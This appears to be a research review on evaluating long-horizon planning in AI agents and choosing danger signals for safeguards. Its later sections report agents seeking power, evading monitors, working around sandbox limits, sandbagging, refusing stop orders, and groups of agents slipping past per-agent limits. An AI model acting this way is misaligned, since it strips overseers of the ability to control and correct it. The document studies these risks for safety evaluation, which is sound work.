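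*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested the ability to revise a plan on 104 tasks on live websites. After a failure, the agent could continue from its last successful step or write a new plan. One round of revision substantially improved the results of GPT-5 nano, the main model tested. However, about a tenth of failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. The tasks typically took about ten actions, so they show little about whether an agent would keep to a goal for weeks.

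YC-Bench, the start-up simulation in which agents see only their last 20 turns, is a better test of lost memory. Many agents don't seem to record their strategy, since only 6 of the 30 runs that He and colleagues analysed had notes listing clients to favour. A useful control would be to give the same notes to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy did equally well, the agent's persistence would depend on its notes, and deleting them might be enough to stop a dangerous project.

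The software around an agent can make it look more persistent than it is by repeating the goal in every prompt. Evaluators should therefore state the goal once and leave the agent to record it. They should also include some impossible tasks, because an agent that never gives up would otherwise get a perfect score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been stuck on such tasks.

### Patience

Researchers usually measure patience by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 immediately and a larger amount after one month to five years. It calculated the interest rate that best explained each model's choices. All but one scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for consistency, and newer models tended to be more consistent.

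*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reached a less favourable result. A model that discounts normally should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows, and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. The two studies used different sums, delays and instructions, so a model may not have a single level of patience that holds across questionnaires.

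Some models appear more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured patience with a standard questionnaire that gives a rate k. A reward delayed by D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its full value, so it loses half its value after 1/k days. People have a k of about 0.013, which means a reward loses half its value for them after about 77 days. The language models had a k below 0.005, so the same loss would take more than 200 days. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a curve of the same form fits GPT-4o's choices closely.

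Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and some questions said the money had to arrive within one to five years. Only the smaller sum met those deadlines, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger one about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Without a test like this, an evaluator might conclude that a model favors long-term rewards when it is actually failing to take dates into account.

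General knowledge is another confound. Someone who can invest at 5% a year should prefer $110 next year to $100 today, however impatient they are, because they can borrow if they need cash sooner. A model that has read about interest rates may apply this reasoning for a user without being patient itself. The prompt's wording can also affect a model's choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues shifted reasoning models toward later rewards by giving them future-oriented prompts.

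These answers may not predict what a model does when it has to wait. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided at every simulated minute whether to keep waiting, and it waited to the end in 76% of 19,200 runs. Agents told to act as children gave in much sooner than those told to act as adults. Nearly all agents with no assigned age or craving for sweets waited. So the result depended mostly on the assigned character. Waiting was also no hardship for the model, since each minute was just another message.

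A better test of behavior would require the agent to give up coins now to get more later. Suppose an agent can pay 20 coins for a machine that produces one coin per round for the next 100 rounds. Buying it is worthwhile only if the agent's discount factor is above about 0.95. An evaluator could vary the price, work out the discount factor implied by the agent's purchases, and compare it with the one implied by its answers to a questionnaire. The agent would know all the payoffs, so it wouldn't need to forecast anything. The instructions shouldn't tell it to maximize its final total, because that would dictate how much it values future coins.

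Even a careful comparison may depend on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of other kinds of values, found that models' stated preferences between abstract values matched their choices in realistic scenarios much better when the models could decline to state a preference. The match disappeared when they could also avoid choosing in the scenarios.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

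An agent can fail a long task because it lacks information, chooses a bad plan or makes mistakes carrying out a good one. Evaluators can separate these causes by running the same tasks with different kinds of help. The following success rates are invented to show the method.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 30% | 30% |
| Given the relevant facts | 40% | 35% |
| Given the facts and a good plan | 80% | 40% |
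| Loss from missing knowledge | 10 points | 5 points |
| Loss from poor planning | 40 points | 5 points |
| Loss from poor execution | 20 points | 60 points |

Agents A and B do equally well alone, but A mainly needs better plans, while B mainly needs to make fewer mistakes. A good plan usually contains facts as well as a sequence of steps, so without the middle condition an evaluator would blame planning for failures caused by missing facts.

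Subtracting one success rate from the other can make a poor executor look like a better planner than it is. When given the facts, B succeeds 35% of the time on its own plans and 40% on good ones. If bad plans always fail, about one in eight of B's plans is bad. If B executed perfectly, those bad plans would lower its success rate by 12.5 points instead of 5. Evaluators should therefore report the ratio of the two success rates as well as the difference.

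Aghzal and colleagues gave web agents plans based on steps that experts had marked as essential. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17%. These small models had much more trouble using websites than deciding what to do on them. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions had no effect on the page.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses an easier method, in which an AI judge scores the plan itself. If a plan scored well but the agent failed, that would suggest a problem with execution. However, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that judged quality correlated only weakly with success on individual tasks (at most 0.18). In simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's highest-rated type of plan succeeded 64% of the time, while a lower-rated type succeeded 91% of the time. Evaluators therefore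 need to have agents carry out the plans as well as judge how sensible they look.

Agents can also understand a situation and still respond badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks and explain each order. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy weekly data. All four identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, yet two did worse overall than a fixed rule that ignored the warning signs. Some responses were too small or too late, and others cost more than they saved. For example, pausing orders during port congestion is a mistake, even if it seems sensible, because goods ordered during the delay arrive as it clears.

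Deb and Krishnan scored the models against a program that received the same weekly data. This is fairer than using a program that can see the hidden problems, though their program did know the exact probabilities behind the simulation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar gap between beliefs and actions in games with hidden information. The gap was smaller in leading models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared with two possible actions and returned with three.

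### Diplomacy and other strategy games

The board game Diplomacy adds opponents who plan and allies who may break their promises. Seven players negotiate before revealing their moves simultaneously. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game in an online league. It scored its messages only by their likely effect on moves in the current turn, and didn't model how they would affect its relationships later. A learned value function helped it take the longer term into account. Cicero's success suggests that an agent can win allies with little explicit lookahead, at least when it has learned which positions are good.

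*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose language models at Diplomacy. Selected models each played France in 20 games against the same line-up. The score adds the number of years a model survives to its supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. In a twenty-year game, a model that survived to the end with five centres would get 25 points, and one that won in year 12 with 18 centres would get 46. This score rewards survival too heavily to be a good measure of power. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) comes closer to measuring power by counting the supply centres and regions each player controls at the end.

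Comparing different models in these games can't separate planning from general intelligence, because a better model may be better at both.

### A proposed experiment

A proposed design varies planning horizon and model capability separately. Four AI agents share a simulated region, starting with equal land and money. They can farm, invest, trade, form alliances or try to take one another's land. The simulation has a 1-in-500 chance of ending each round, so no agent can prepare for a known final round. Two agents use a more capable model and two use a less capable one, as ranked by tests that contain no long tasks. In each pair, one agent has a planning horizon of 200 rounds and the other has a horizon of 10.

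To limit an agent to planning ten rounds ahead, researchers could train it on rewards from only the next ten rounds, let its forecasting tool look no further than that, and erase its notes every ten rounds. Telling it to think only ten rounds ahead wouldn't be enough, because it might ignore the instruction. The three restrictions affect patience, lookahead and persistence respectively, so researchers should also test each one alone. They could also change patience by altering a model's internal activity while it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and made the odds of a long-term choice about 3.4 times higher, though stronger changes damaged its writing. Whatever the method, the agents' scores on short tasks should stay the same, because a drop would mean that the restriction had reduced general ability too.

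The outcome would be each agent's average share of land and income over the last 100 rounds. In those rounds, the other agents would get at least one chance to unite against the leader, to test whether its position lasts. The table shows invented results that would support each view.

| View favoured | More capable, long horizon | More capable, short horizon | Less capable, long horizon | Less capable, short horizon |
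|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning confers power | 42% | 8% | 42% | 8% |
| General intelligence confers power | 42% | 42% | 8% | 8% |
| Planning helps only capable agents | 64% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Neither matters much | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The researchers would test the view that power depends on position by giving a randomly chosen agent twice as much land in some games. If that agent usually kept its lead regardless of its model or horizon, position would matter most. If short-horizon agents took large shares and kept them when the others united, that would support the view that AI can gain power without long plans. To find out whether a longer horizon follows from intelligence, they would also run games without restrictions and see whether the more capable agents chose to plan further ahead.

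Twenty games would probably be too few. If the gap between two agents' shares varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers would need about 200 games to detect an average gap of 5 points reliably.

The rules of the simulation could also decide the result. The long-horizon agents would almost certainly win if the best investments took 50 rounds to pay off and nothing unexpected happened, but they would probably lose if random disasters destroyed most investments. The researchers would therefore have to vary how long investments take to pay off and how unpredictable the simulation is, and report where a longer horizon stops helping.

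How much horizon matters compared with intelligence also depends on the range tested for each. Extending the horizon from 10 rounds to 200 might matter more than switching between two similar models, but less than switching from a very weak model to a very strong one. The fairest ranges would match the differences among the AI systems that companies use.

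## Which planning abilities to treat as danger signals

Nobody has yet run an experiment that separates planning from general intelligence, but developers already have to decide which AI systems need stronger safeguards. A danger signal is a measured ability or tendency whose appearance should trigger those safeguards. Several official and company documents mention long-term planning, but none sets a measurable threshold for planning on its own.

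### What official texts and companies already track

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists long-horizon planning among nine dangerous capabilities and gives one of the fullest definitions of it. A model has this capability if it can make plans with many interdependent steps, in many domains, and adapt them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries. The plans must also work in new settings without much trial and error. This definition requires more than completing long tasks, but it doesn't specify how many steps are enough or how skilled the adversary must be.

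Later official texts mostly mention planning but define it less fully. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) makes loss of control one of four risks that developers must assess. It lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can contribute to such risks, and leaves developers to define their own risk levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarizes evidence and doesn't set thresholds. It treats carrying out long-term plans as one of several abilities an AI would need to escape human control.

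OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a category that comes close to planning, "long-range autonomy", which it defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction and cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack. This is only a research category, so no level of it triggers safeguards by itself. But if a model reaches a High or Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. The framework warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to track all other risks. The reporting requirement is no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out critical cyber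 capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the highest tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. One example is a model that follows detailed plans undetected and acquires resources while people try to stop it. That describes strategic planning well, but the tier has no numerical test, and OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

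Google DeepMind used to have two levels of "instrumental reasoning", or reasoning about the means to a goal. The second covered models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their written reasoning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaces them with one, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this level when its instrumental reasoning makes it so good at understanding its circumstances and avoiding basic oversight that the company can't rule out a serious loss of control. Planning presumably contributes to both skills, but the framework doesn't specify how far ahead a model must plan.

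Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The policy includes no measure of planning, but its threshold depends on a system's access as well as its abilities, which fits the sceptics' view that power depends partly on position.

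### What models can do and what they tend to do

Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do. A model that can gather resources for a long plan may never do it, so evaluators also need to measure what models tend to do.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. It counted models as seeking power if they acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted shutdown more than their tasks required. Each run had ten maintenance tasks of up to 25 turns each. Some runs included a warning that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and some included a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

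An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28% and 1.54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the total, but some of its rate came from confusion. It could see a list of upcoming tasks and would start the next one without being asked, guessing the instructions from the task's name. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate, though the study was too small to detect modest effects.

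Azarm and colleagues found more power-seeking when models worked longer on a task. The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Longer attempts give a model more chances to misbehave, but probably not nine times as many. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns. It never cheated, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks.

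The low rates don't show that these models would behave well over months. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing models over days or weeks, because their own runs may have been too short for a model to benefit from accumulating control. They also checked their judge by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 runs, and the judge flagged all of them. The judge can therefore recognize blatant cases, but it might still miss a model that prepares slowly.

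The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues found a similar gap. Both self-preservation studies it assessed put models in a sudden crisis, and neither tested whether a model would gather resources or act early against a distant threat. The review rated no property above "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of harm. It also warned that researchers mostly test each property in isolation, although one property may make another more dangerous.

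In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues try to combine such properties. They gave 13 models 29 tests of misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and skill at evading monitors, then multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that a loss of control requires all three. A model that scored 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would have a higher average than one that scored 0.5 on each, but a lower product (0.08 compared with 0.13).

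To check these scores, the researchers ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and a monitoring AI didn't catch it. Across the 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate, so it accounted for about 70% of the variation. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Capability alone didn't explain the results, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

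The test was fairly favourable to the framework, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around properties they had already measured. Some scenarios also included instructions to take the harmful action, so the failure rate partly reflects obedience. Huang and colleagues treated planning as part of autonomy and didn't score it separately, so their result supports combining signals but can't show how much planning adds.

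### Five signals

A good danger signal is something that a bid for power requires but most ordinary work doesn't. METR's time horizon fails this test because any agent that does long programming jobs will score well on it. Lookahead in puzzles also fails, because it shows little about how an agent treats people who get in its way. The following five abilities are better candidates.

| Ability or tendency | Why it matters | Possible test | Likely false alarm |
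|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning against an opponent | People will resist a bid for power | A skilled opponent blocks the agent's first plan in an unfamiliar game | The opponent is weak or predictable |
| Gathering resources for later use | Early gains can support many later plans | Leave spare money, passwords or computing power within reach that the task doesn't require | The agent misreads its task or makes sensible backups |
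| Success under delayed feedback | An agent can't learn by trial and error if results take months | Give the agent the same decisions with results after a day, a month and a year | A memorized rule works at any delay |
| Carrying a purpose across sessions | A long plan has to survive restarts | Cancel a goal, restart the agent with its notes, and see whether it still pursues the goal | The notes don't mention the cancellation |
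| Planning not visible in written reasoning | People who monitor the reasoning would miss the plan | Turn off written reasoning and set problems that require several steps of foresight | The agent remembers the answer |

Resource gathering is probably the most useful of the five, because evaluators can compare what an agent took with what its task required. But Azarm and colleagues found that their AI judges shared the models' uncertainty about what a task required, and initially flagged too much. Evaluators should therefore also check whether the agent later uses what it took. An agent that copies a password and never uses it may only have been careless, but using it three weeks later for something nobody requested is much more worrying.

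Carrying a purpose across sessions isn't dangerous in itself, and an agent that forgets its limits can be more dangerous than one that remembers everything. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The test in the table therefore looks for a purpose that continues after the user withdraws it. Evaluators should also look for purposes that nobody assigned.

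Evaluators can reasonably test whether an agent obeys a cancellation, but they have to give it reason to believe the cancellation is genuine. In SysAdmin, models sometimes received a security alert telling them to abandon their work, with a code they had seen in their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as user messages instead of system messages, which the researchers could not send it partway through a run. Refusing a genuine order to stop is a problem, but so is obeying anyone who has learned the code. Azarm and colleagues recorded refusals of the alert separately from power-seeking.

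### Why combinations matter more than one score

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous systems are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 AI systems would use a long plan to take power from people, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It will flag 212 systems, of which 16 are dangerous. If developers act only when two independent tests of this kind agree, they will get about 52 alarms, of which 13 are real. The share of alarms that are real rises from 8% to 25%, but the developers miss seven dangerous systems instead of four.

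This calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, but tests of two planning abilities probably wouldn't, since a more capable model tends to do better on both. Testing for an ability and a tendency should add more information than testing for two abilities. An agent that replans well against opponents may simply be a good negotiator. If it also collects passwords it doesn't need and never mentions them in its reasoning, its developers should remove its access until they find out why.

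Developers can miss fewer dangerous systems by matching their response to the evidence. One signal could lead to more testing, and a combination could lead to constant monitoring or a pause. The response should also depend on what the system can reach. An agent that shows two signals while running a company's payroll needs a faster response than one that shows three in a sealed test environment.

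### Objections and replies

Nearly every ability in the table also makes an agent more useful. A purchasing agent has to respond when a supplier changes its terms, and a research agent has to continue a project after a restart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built for very long tasks, that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, it often looked for a way around them, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Some of its actions looked acceptable one at a time but added up to something OpenAI would not have approved.

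OpenAI's response shows that a danger signal doesn't have to lead to a ban like the one Cohen and colleagues propose. The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the replay covered only a small set of cases, and OpenAI assessed its own system. OpenAI has also had to keep adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

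Training can also reduce risk without making a model much less useful. Huang and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, against the misaligned motives on which it had scored worst. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average score on general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. A monitor with information about the model's weaknesses lowered the failure rate further, to 22%.

Another objection is that models will soon get near-perfect scores on any test of planning, as they have on the standard PlanBench problems. Contests against an opponent should stay useful for longer, because evaluators can replace the opponent with a stronger one. Tests of what a model tends to do don't saturate in the same way, since a model doesn't take more unneeded passwords just because it is more capable. When a test of ability saturates, developers should assume the model has the ability. OpenAI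 has already treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

Developers can also rely less on thresholds. Anthropic has committed to writing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it doesn't want to depend only on threshold assessments. Such reports can consider a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's broader Risk Reports but points out that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Outside evaluators would need access to the models and test records to check the reports.

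A model may recognize a test and hide what it can do, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Huang and colleagues found that 13 models were already good at recognizing their circumstances (average score 0.71) but much less inclined to underperform deliberately (average 0.18). That is mildly reassuring about those models, though one that concealed its abilities well would also get a low score for deliberate underperformance.

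If a score multiplies several abilities together, a model could greatly distort it by hiding just one. For example, a model that scored 0.1 for evasion when its true level was 0.5 would reduce its total by four-fifths. Evaluators can limit this distortion by using a high estimate for any ability the model might be hiding, as OpenAI's framework recommends when developers can't overcome deliberate underperformance. They can also train a copy of the model on the test tasks, which should make it harder for the copy to fail on purpose.

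Tendencies are harder to test this way, because a model can hide them just by behaving well. Developers can watch for the same signals in real work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They would need to limit the model's access at first, since otherwise the first clear signal might come too late for them to respond. Even this wouldn't catch a model that waited until it had more access.

Finally, a group of agents may be able to do what none of its members can. SysAdmin tested one agent at a time, but hundreds worked together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Limits on individual agents can miss what a group does. If each of 700 agents can take $20 worth of extra computing power without setting off an alarm, together they can take $14,000 worth.

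Evaluators should test agents in the groups that companies use, with the same shared files and message channels, and count resources for the group as a whole. They should also check whether one agent continues pursuing another's goal after the other has stopped. Nobody can test every group, but companies can reduce the number that need testing by restricting which agents can communicate with one another.
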